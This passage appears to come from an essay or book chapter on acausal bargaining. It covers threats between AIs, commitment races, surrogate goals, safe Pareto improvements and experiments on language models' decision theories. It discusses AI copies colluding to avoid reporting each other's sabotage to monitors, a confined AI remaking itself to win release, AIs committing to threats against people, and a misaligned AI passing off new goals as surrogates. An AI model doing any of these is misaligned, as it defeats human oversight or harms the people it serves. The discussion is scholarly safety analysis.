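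Critch therefore needs a separate reason to expect decent norms. His reason is based on boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Boundaries are easy to notice and matter to almost anything that wants to keep existing, so many different minds are likely to think of norms about them. Under such norms, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth or send us copies of themselves.

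Wei Dai asked in the comments why civilizations wouldn't instead work out their values and merge them into one utility function. Critch replied that they would still need boundaries to decide how to merge, and to protect themselves from any that had exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. Dai also suspected that most participants might be unaligned AIs, which would make their norms harder to predict. Another commenter asked why powerful aliens would bother to treat us well when we have so little to contribute.

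Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and says the norms don't solve AI safety. A developer would still have to make her AI respect boundaries, including those of the people around it.

### Norms that nobody has seen

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an online essay from 2026, describes Bostrom's argument as a ladder in which each rung depends on the ones below. The argument requires advanced civilizations to be rational in some recognisable way, coordinate with each other, and have stable preferences about distant places. Those preferences must also give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of being right. At 60% per step, it would have about an 8% chance.

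Many advanced civilizations might never join a host. They could lie dormant until the universe is cooler and computation more efficient, hide from everyone else, or not care about other places. Even those that wanted to coordinate might be too different to predict one another. The essay suggests a few norms that cooperative civilizations might share, such as having accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, preventing extreme suffering and avoiding irreversible mistakes. The list is sensible, but it is a human's guess about which norms aliens would find reasonable.

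Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence would guess better. It would have more to reason with, although it might still need evidence from space to learn whether a host exists. Early tests in the essay gave several language models different written constitutions to try to steer their views on these questions. Different families of models tended towards different positions, and the constitutions didn't easily move them away from a human-centred view. The models are much weaker than a superintelligence, so the tests show only that present systems don't converge on one answer.

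Humans could delay committing to these norms until they or their AI knew more, but Bostrom points out that knowing more can remove a reason to comply. Like mutual insurance against AI takeover, rules that protect the weak may appeal less to a civilization that knows it is strong. A builder who wanted her AI to follow such rules might have to commit it to them before it learned its position, as Matolcsi's simulators do with the AIs they test.

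### A divided or cruel host

The members of the host may disagree. Bostrom thinks a good cosmic citizen could then help make peace, since countries at war may each wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. He adds that a clumsy peacemaker can do harm or get drawn into the fight.

Deferring to a divided host also requires a way to weigh its members. Suppose there are ten civilizations, one with ten trillion inhabitants and the other nine with a billion each. The large one has 10% of the votes if each civilization gets one vote, and 99.9% if each person does. Bostrom says that we shouldn't insist on the system that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another, but this advice is useful only if we can find out which system it uses.

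The moral case for following the cosmic host's norms would be weaker if the host were cruel. A guest should put up with odd house rules, but not if they require her to hurt another guest. Knowing more than we do wouldn't make the host kinder, particularly if Dai is right that much of it may consist of unaligned AIs. The essay on the cosmic host also distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect one another to comply, from rules that one party can impose on the rest almost effortlessly. We could have a prudential reason to obey such a rule without having a moral one.

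Someone who keeps a norm because she thinks it is right is not giving in to a threat. She would keep it even without a penalty, so the host gains nothing by threatening her. For someone who complies out of prudence, the result of the baseline test depends on what the host does. A host that trades only with civilizations that keep its norms is making an offer, but a host that punishes the others purely to win obedience is making a threat.

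But by that test, a law against burglary is also a threat, because the state wouldn't punish burglars if it couldn't hope to deter anyone. Few people would call obeying that law a surrender to extortion. Boundaries help explain the difference. A host that punishes invaders is protecting what it already has, while one that punishes a civilization for its conduct at home is trying to control something that isn't the host's own. A builder could therefore make her AI honour norms against invading others and refuse demands about how people live on Earth. A demand about whether or when to build superintelligence is harder to classify, because what she builds may not stay on Earth.

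## Threats between AIs as a reason for care in what is deployed

Anyone who wants something from an AI that cares about people can threaten to hurt them. The same threat would not influence an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Giving an AI good values therefore also gives other powerful agents a way to put pressure on it. How people fare will depend partly on how the AI bargains: what it demands, which threats it gives in to, and what it commits to in advance. A developer who deploys an AI is choosing how it bargains as well as its goals, even if she has never thought about its bargaining.

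### Worse than indifference

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines people building an AI with the right values that then gets into fights across the multiverse with AIs that have other values. He thinks we would then wish we had built a paperclipper instead.

An AI that is almost aligned may be a greater worry. If its builders get its concern for people right but make it slightly too stubborn, it might refuse a demand that people would gladly have met. The AI making the threat may then carry it out, and people would suffer because their own AI's concern for them made them worth threatening. An indifferent AI would probably just kill them, which someone who thinks some fates are worse than death could reasonably prefer.

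In the deployment example, let *e* be the probability that an aligned AI ends up in a conflict in which somebody carries out threats against people, and suppose the developer values that outcome at −1,000. An aligned AI is then worth 100(1 − e) − 1,000e, which is better than the 0 she gets from an indifferent AI unless *e* is above 1/11, or about 9%. But if she puts the chance of alignment at 0.8, deploying is worth 80 − 880e, which falls below the 75 from waiting once *e* is above about 0.57%. So a risk far too small to make her prefer an indifferent AI could still be a good reason to wait, provided she used the time to make such conflicts less likely.

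There is a good case against the more extreme conclusion. Others have little reason to threaten an AI that is known not to give in. An AI able to run a civilization may also be good at avoiding pointless wars. And building an AI that is indifferent to people wouldn't protect them from being used in threats. A paperclipper that had taken over the Earth could threaten to harm its inhabitants to get something from AIs elsewhere that cared about them, such as the survivors' AIs in Matolcsi's scheme. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, and he offers it as a reason to work on bargaining before building a powerful AI, not as a reason to build one that doesn't care.

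### A race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, the first driver's coming first:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
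| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the other driver dares with probability *d*, daring is worth 5 − 14*d* to the first driver and swerving is worth 3 − 2*d*, so she should dare only if *d* is below 1/6. But if she throws her steering wheel out of the window where he can see it, he gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 5.

Suppose each driver can either throw out the wheel immediately or take time to think. If only one takes time to think, that driver sees the other's commitment and swerves. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. If both think first, we assume they work out a sensible arrangement and get 3 each. These are the same payoffs as before, so deciding when to commit is itself a game of Chicken. A driver who believes there is less than a 1/6 chance that the other is committing right now does better to commit first and think later. More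 thought might lead to a wiser commitment, but it also gives the other driver time to commit first.

In what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before the other does. He expects such races among agents who consider only the consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. He calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to anyone who has already committed.

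People seldom get far in commitment races because they can't bind themselves very firmly. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't commit herself to doing it. An AI might be able to commit itself to a threat by rewriting its code. It might also be able to prove its commitment more easily than a person could, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate.

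Even AIs that only wanted to protect themselves from bullying could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing unreasonable demands but disagree about what is reasonable. The first uses the Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein favours for ECL. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing a territory, and the first AI's utility is its share while the second's is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the territory, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second 38.2%. If each insists on the share its own rule gives it, they fight, because their demands add up to 104.9% of the territory.

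An AI could try to avoid this by rejecting unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If it thinks an even split is fair and another AI demands 60%, it could accept with probability 0.8. The other AI would then expect only 48%, and would do better to ask for half. This works well against an AI that foresees it. But if the other AI has already committed to demanding 60% because it expected a more timid opponent, the two will fight one time in five.

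Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI which fell for the argument to commit immediately would fall for many other silly arguments for immediate action, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but doesn't think people should count on it.

### When the parties only predict each other

In a game of chicken, each driver can see whether the other still has a steering wheel. Distant AIs can't see each other, so what matters is which one learns about the other's commitment before deciding, not which one commits first in time. As with Roko's basilisk, each side does better if the other adjusts, so each AI gains if the other is the one that studies its opponent.

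Adopting an updateless theory means making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo thinks AIs would have strong reasons to do this as early as possible. But a real AI can't instantly work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory first. While it thinks, others may be predicting its thoughts and making commitments based on those predictions, and it can't bluff them. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

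An AI might escape this pressure by refusing to model anyone else until it had chosen its own commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, originally relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still hoped the proposed solution would at least prevent disaster when the two sides' commitments overlapped only a little, as in the 104.9% example.

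Prediction can also make a crash less likely when the AIs reason alike. Suppose an EDT AI thinks that a similar AI will dare with probability 0.3 if it dares itself and 0.1 if it swerves. Daring is then worth 5 − 14 × 0.3 = 0.8 and swerving is worth 3 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.8, so it swerves. A CDT AI that put the probability at 0.15 whatever it did would expect 2.9 from daring and 2.7 from swerving, so it would dare. The difference of only 0.2 between the EDT AI's two probabilities is enough to change the decision here. Such a dependence won't help two AIs that have each concluded, by different reasoning, that the other will give way.

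### Conditional disclosure

In a 2020 research agenda on conflict between AIs, Jesse Clifton suggested that making advanced AIs handle these decision problems correctly could matter even more than giving them the right goals, because acausal dealings might involve vast numbers of distant agents. He and DiGiovanni later worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk on conflicts that arise because each side knows things the other doesn't.

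*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. Suppose, for example, that the disputed territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. The second country wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it would rather fight than accept less than 70 if strong, or less than 20 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent is strong. If it offers 70, its opponent will always accept, and it keeps 30. If it offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, so it expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66. It therefore offers 20, and if the opponent is strong, they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

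A strong country could avoid war by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, and the other country would attack it. If the strong country would lose 30 in that attack, disclosure isn't worthwhile, because avoiding war would gain it at most 20.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that discloses that side's secrets and keeps to an agreed settlement only if the other side's device does the same. If the other device is different, the first reveals nothing and punishes the other side. The strong country can now let the inspectors in because the first country's device rules out the attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it as severely as possible. The players don't have to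 trust each other to tell the truth, because the devices let them withhold information but not fake it.

The theorem rules out private information as a sufficient reason for such agents to fight. It doesn't show that they will choose a good settlement, since wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria, and two AIs that prefer different settlements can still clash. It also assumes that all the agents start with the same beliefs about what private information the others may have, that they commit simultaneously, and that each can verify what the others' devices will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this. AIs trained separately by different companies might not understand each other's commitments unless the companies planned for it.

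In the theorem, each device cooperates only with the exact devices in an agreed set. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that judges other programs by what they do. With a small probability it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it checks whether the others would cooperate with it. This stops the programs from simulating one another forever, but makes them slightly exploitable. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Reading another program's code could also expose its secrets, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs put copies of themselves in a sealed box that lets out only what the devices have agreed to share.

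Distant AIs that can only predict each other cannot inspect each other's code, so their predictions would need to be about as reliable as reading it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can also do harm by making aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Surrogate goals

If some conflicts are unavoidable, developers could try to make them less harmful by giving an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what people care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

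*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has handed the decision to an AI and told it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

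Say that the market is worth 50 to each of them, that the advertisements would cost Alice 10 and Bob 100, and that the AI gives in 60% of the time. The expected results of a threat are:

| Alice threatens to | Alice's gain | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|
| run the advertisements | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70 |
| burn the same amount of money | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 |

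Alice is equally well off either way, so Bob needs to give her a reason to prefer the harmless threat. He could make the AI slightly more willing to give in to harmless threats, or less willing to give in to ordinary ones. The second option is risky if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, because she may keep making ordinary threats and, since the AI gives in less, carry them out more often.

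Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They sampled each model's answer to each scenario 20 times and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

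They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
- A variant of this procedure used a model with extra training in translation.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught a model to answer both kinds of threat alike.

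Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. With the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The methods were also tested for side effects in 1,216 situations where a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, apparently because that model refused more questions.

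These results are encouraging, but the models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. Some models never gave in to anything, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the basic instructions. The experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they don't show whether another AI would notice the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

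To do so, a distant AI would have to predict that the surrogate goal existed and what it was. The goal would therefore have to be one that other superintelligences could guess, like the cookie in Bostrom's proposal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, the people would tell their representatives to do their best, but they could instead agree to have the representatives consider only some of the options and value the outcomes differently. In one example, two countries both want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil, but fear a war if both insist.

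Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how such a change could work in Chicken. They give the second driver an extra option, Concede, which gets her nothing and gives the first driver 8. She never chooses it, because swerving is always better for her, but the drivers can use it to make an agreement. They write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and commit beforehand to what they will do for each result. The payoffs are:

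| What the drivers choose | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3 out of the 8. If both write "swerve", the first pays her 4. If both write "dare", they actually crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of −2.

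Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice. Daring is still best only when the chance that the other driver will dare is below 1/6. If they play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither does worse and at least one always does better. They don't have to agree on who would have won. An agreement to take 4 each might fail because both drivers expected to get 5, but a driver who was right to expect 5 still gets it in the new game.

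Some games allow no improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that more improvements become possible if the players can also commit to destroying some of their own winnings, paying each other, or selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. In randomly generated games, these extra commitments made improvements substantially more frequent and larger, and payments between players helped most.

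### Will anyone keep to it?

Once Bob's AI has a surrogate goal, Bob has a reason to cheat. He loses nothing when Alice burns her money, so he would like the AI to refuse whenever she threatens to burn it. If she discovers that it will refuse, she will expect to lose 10 by making the harmless threat and gain 26 by making the ordinary one. She will go back to the advertisements, and Bob's expected loss will return to 70. The surrogate goal therefore works only if Alice can verify that the AI has it and that Bob can't secretly remove it.

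Alice may also change her behaviour in ways Bob hasn't allowed for. Many people who would never run a smear campaign might threaten to burn their own money. Bob now loses 30 instead of 70 from each threat, so he is worse off if the surrogate goal makes threats more than 7/3 times as common.

A spiteful Alice, who values Bob's suffering for its own sake, would be harder to redirect to the harmless threat. If hurting him is worth 3 to her, carrying out the real threat leaves her only 7 worse off, and making that threat is worth 27.2 to her on average. She would prefer the harmless threat only if Bob's AI gave in to it slightly more than 62% of the time. A very spiteful AI might want to hurt people even if it gained nothing else, and no surrogate goal would satisfy it.

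Another kind of safe Pareto improvement limits the damage after bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would but, if their demands clash, replace the result with one that is better for everybody. For example, two AIs could simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting.

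Making conflict less destructive can encourage AIs to demand more. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100, and each can demand 60 or be modest. Two modest AIs get 50 each, a modest one facing a demand for 60 accepts 40, and if both demand 60, they go to war and end up with 10 each. Demanding 60 is then the better choice only if the chance that the other is modest is above 75%. If they agree in advance that a clash will give each of them 40 instead of 10, demanding 60 is better whenever there is any chance that the other is modest. Both may end up demanding 60 and getting 40, when they might otherwise have had 50.

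*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses conditions that could prevent this. An AI might join such an arrangement only if the other AI's demands would be the same if it refused. Or it might join only if the other demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that there would be no arrangement. The second condition is stricter. For example, an AI that expects its opponent to join might demand 60 whether or not the opponent does, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected no arrangement. DiGiovanni isn't sure which condition is necessary. He also notes that earlier results on when AIs would agree to an arrangement assume that they commit simultaneously and can check what the other would have done in different circumstances. Even AIs that are willing to join an arrangement might insist on different ones and come into conflict over which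 to use.

DiGiovanni (2026) expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks they or their developers might first make a hasty commitment that rules these improvements out. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* gives guidance on running the tests. In his experience, current models reason poorly about the subject even with a lot of background material. It is hard to know how far results from current models will apply to more capable systems, and he accepts that clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases.

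A developer might have to decide whether to give an AI a surrogate goal before she deploys it. If the AI gets the goal after it has decided what to demand, its opponents may suspect that it is asking for more because it no longer fears their threats. She could also rule out a surrogate goal by accident, for example by forbidding the AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult anyone. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned AI could claim that any new goal it wanted was a surrogate.

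## Which decision theory the AI itself would follow

Most of the exchanges described so far work only if the AI reasons acausally, though Matolcsi's simulations can work even on a CDT AI. How seriously to take each exchange therefore depends partly on the AI's decision theory. Its builders may choose that theory, or it may be an unplanned result of their training methods, and an AI that can rewrite itself may later change it.

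### The successor that a CDT agent would build

A builder who follows CDT might not want her AI to follow it. Suppose she is designing an AI to face Newcomb's problem on her behalf, and the predictor will make its forecast by examining the finished AI. Her design will then causally affect what the predictor puts in the opaque box. She can expect $990,000 if she builds a one-boxer and $11,000 if she builds a two-boxer, so she builds a one-boxer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should. By committing he means effectively turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, which is close to what an AI designer does.

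Now suppose that the predictor made its forecast last year by studying the designer. What she builds today can't affect that forecast, so a two-boxing AI will get $1,000 more. She would therefore want an AI that takes one box when the prediction depends on its design and both boxes when it doesn't.

If the AI won't be able to tell which situation it is in, she has to choose one policy for both. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor will examine the finished AI. One-boxing gains $979,000 if it does and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, so she should build a one-boxer if

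p × 979,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,

which means that *p* must be above about one in a thousand. A CDT designer who is at all unsure about the timing will usually build an AI that one-boxes.

The date of a prediction is only a rough guide to whether the prediction depends on the AI's design. What the designer builds today won't affect a forecast that someone makes next year from her old letters, or one made at any later time in a galaxy that no signal from Earth can reach.

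An AI that starts out following CDT and can rewrite itself is in the designer's position. It would want to become an agent that others can rely on in future, but it would see no benefit in keeping bargains that other parties made on the strength of predictions it can no longer affect:

| Other party | Does its prediction depend on the AI's new design? | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| People who have already released the AI, hoping for repayment | No | Keeps everything |
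| People supposedly under threat before the AI existed | No | Leaves them alone |
| Unreachable civilizations that practise ECL | No | Ignores them |
| An AI that will inspect its code before bargaining | Yes | Keeps its agreements and tries to be known for refusing threats |

The first row would change if developers kept the AI confined and inspected it after it had rewritten itself. The AI could then get itself released by becoming one that rewards them, provided they could tell that it had.

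An EDT designer would go somewhat further. She would see building a one-boxer as evidence that a forecast was favourable, even if someone had made that forecast last year by studying her. But she wouldn't design an AI to pay up on a bet that she already knew she had lost. Only a designer who was already updateless would do that, so an AI is unlikely to acquire a reason to honour very old bargains just by improving itself, and would have to get one from its builders or its training.

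### What training rewards

Today's language models get their way of making decisions from the text they learned from and from later training, not from a decision theory that developers wrote in. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, distinguishes the philosophical question of which decision theory is right from the question of how to implement one in an AI.

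Reinforcement learning may favour causal decision theory. In *Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory* (2026), Mallen considers a model that plays prisoner's dilemmas during training. Player 2 is no more likely to cooperate in attempts where player 1 cooperates, so defecting earns more reward and training reinforces it.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which this happened. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, telling it each time that the other player was a copy of itself. Two copies that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. For each prompt at each training step, the model made 16 attempts, and the researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against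 the other 15.

If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The average is 0.75. Training strengthens whatever led to above-average scores and weakens whatever led to below-average ones, so the model defects more often next time. This continues until nearly every attempt defects and the average score is close to 0, although it would be 1 if they all cooperated.

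The pressure to defect comes from comparing attempts by the same model with each other. If a developer instead trained two separate models, had each play only its own copies, and kept the one with the higher average score, they would keep the cooperator. Training could therefore favour either disposition, depending on what the developer compares.

Near the start of training, Kimi's reasoning could lead it to cooperate. In one prompt, two vendors each had to hold their prices or slash them. Kimi first noted that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did, then reasoned at length that the other vendor, a copy of itself, would reach the same conclusion, and held its prices. After 70 steps, when the training had converged, Kimi's choices had changed, and so had its opinions about decision theory. Across 1,000 answers, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory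 (CDT) as the correct one.

The researchers made the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. They think a company is very unlikely to train a model specifically on twin prisoner's dilemmas. More ordinary tasks with several AIs might have a similar but perhaps much weaker effect, and further training might easily undo it. One commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thinks that FDT, like CDT, should probably recommend defecting in this set-up. If so, Kimi could have learned to defect without learning CDT, although that wouldn't by itself explain why it came to endorse CDT in discussion.

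### Steering the AI or leaving the question open

Developers might prefer an AI that doesn't cooperate with its copies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 points out that models disposed to EDT might cooperate without communicating, which could make it harder to use them to monitor each other.

Suppose two copies of a model check each other's code for sabotage. Each gains 1 by reporting the other and loses 3 if the other reports it. A copy that follows CDT reports, because reporting leaves it better off by 1 whatever the other does. A copy that follows EDT keeps quiet if the dependence between their choices is above 1/3, which copies of one model could easily exceed. For a similar reason, the proposal to pay misaligned AIs for their cooperation recommended making some AIs less likely to reason acausally.

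But Anthropic also notes that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with an AI disposed to EDT. Two such AIs working for rival companies or countries might avoid a conflict that two CDT AIs would fight. A developer could want one disposition in the AIs that monitor other AIs and another in the AIs that negotiate. The researchers who trained Kimi don't say which theory models should favour. They want to measure the effects of training and test ways of countering them, so that developers can shape these attitudes deliberately instead of accepting whatever RL produces.

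There is also a case for keeping an AI undecided for as long as possible. People haven't settled which decision theory is right, and a powerful AI that bound itself to a mistaken one might be impossible to correct. Kokotajlo had the same concern on a smaller scale when he was relieved that he couldn't bind himself to his own resolution to be updateless. DiGiovanni worries that a hasty commitment could rule out better ways of bargaining.

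Leaving the AI undecided has drawbacks, though. By the CDT designer's reasoning, the AI loses influence over every prediction that others make before it commits itself. It also still has to act, and if its developers don't train its attitudes toward decision theory, RL may push it toward one theory anyway. Keeping it undecided would take deliberate training and testing too. Developers could more realistically aim for an AI that understands the theories, can act sensibly in ordinary cases and won't make irreversible commitments while the question remains open.

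### What models answer

In 2024, Oesterheld and four colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, which separates how well a model understands decision theory from which theory it favours. A capability question has a correct answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a situation. An attitude question asks what the agent should do when the theories disagree. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2024 finding, models that answered more of the capability questions correctly also tended to favour EDT over CDT.

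The benchmark is now called DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions, and random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right. The best models can therefore identify what each theory recommends, at least in problems as short as these.

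Anthropic tested several of its recent models and found the same correlation. It also found that a model understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often when it was allowed to do more computation before answering. This could mean that careful thought leads towards EDT, or that the extra computation gives a model more chance to recall what people have written about these problems.

A weaker model may favour EDT partly because it doesn't understand CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis that collected 5,760 answers from language models, found 84% average support for EDT. But the models got 93.8% of questions about EDT right and only 48.7% of those about CDT. Poor understanding can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's models agree with EDT more as their understanding improves.

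The score for agreement with EDT is also imprecise. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, reviewed those on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were "confounded", because a model could give the CDT answer for some other reason. In one, an assistant notices that a program will produce an AI that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Opus said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but it may have thought that an assistant needn't mention it. Of the other 17, Cooper judged that EDT and FDT gave the same answer in 13, so Opus departed from both there.

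On most of the attitude questions, a model that favours FDT would give the same answers as one that favours EDT. Anthropic therefore read 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic suggests that the model may lean towards FDT, though it had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends on these questions. The researchers who trained Kimi got a similar result when they asked models directly which theory they preferred. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 of their answers.

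One of the problems on which Mythos 5 disagreed with EDT concerns blackmail. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she will refuse. A scandal would cost her $150 million. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. If the chance of one is 1%, a policy of paying loses 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = $100.5 million on average, while a policy of refusing loses 0.01 × 150 = $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused. An AI that consistently reasoned this way would be harder to extort than one that followed EDT.

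It is unclear whether these preferences will last as companies change their training. The Kimi experiment suggests that a modest amount of training can shift them. On 24 of DTBench's attitude questions, the model switched from an answer that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it switched the other way. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) nor its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists a decision-theory evaluation in its contents.

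### From answers to conduct

A model's answer to a question about blackmail is weak evidence of what it would do if blackmailed. In the transcript about the letter, Mythos 5 recognised the problem, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that discusses it, and noted which answer the questioner probably expected. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

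Models may also have learned the famous examples without the general principle. jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* informally tested several models, and all of them took one box. Pilot results suggested that fewer would cooperate with a twin, although the two problems have much the same structure. A commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", LessWrong's usual name for it, and suspected that they one-box partly because their training data included LessWrong.

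Kimi's answers after training also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, and its reasoning seemed to shift towards agreeing that cooperation is rational. If mentioning a website can reverse a model's stated view, that view is not a reliable basis for predicting how the model would divide a galaxy's resources.

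An AI can also act on a different decision theory from the one it endorses. Mallen points out that a model that acts on CDT to get reward might still endorse EDT in a philosophical discussion if it expected that to be rewarded. Tests in which a model has something to gain or lose would be more informative than questionnaires, particularly if the model can't tell it is being tested. But the stakes would still be small, and the model would be far weaker than a superintelligence, which could think for much longer, rewrite itself and notice considerations that no present model has raised.

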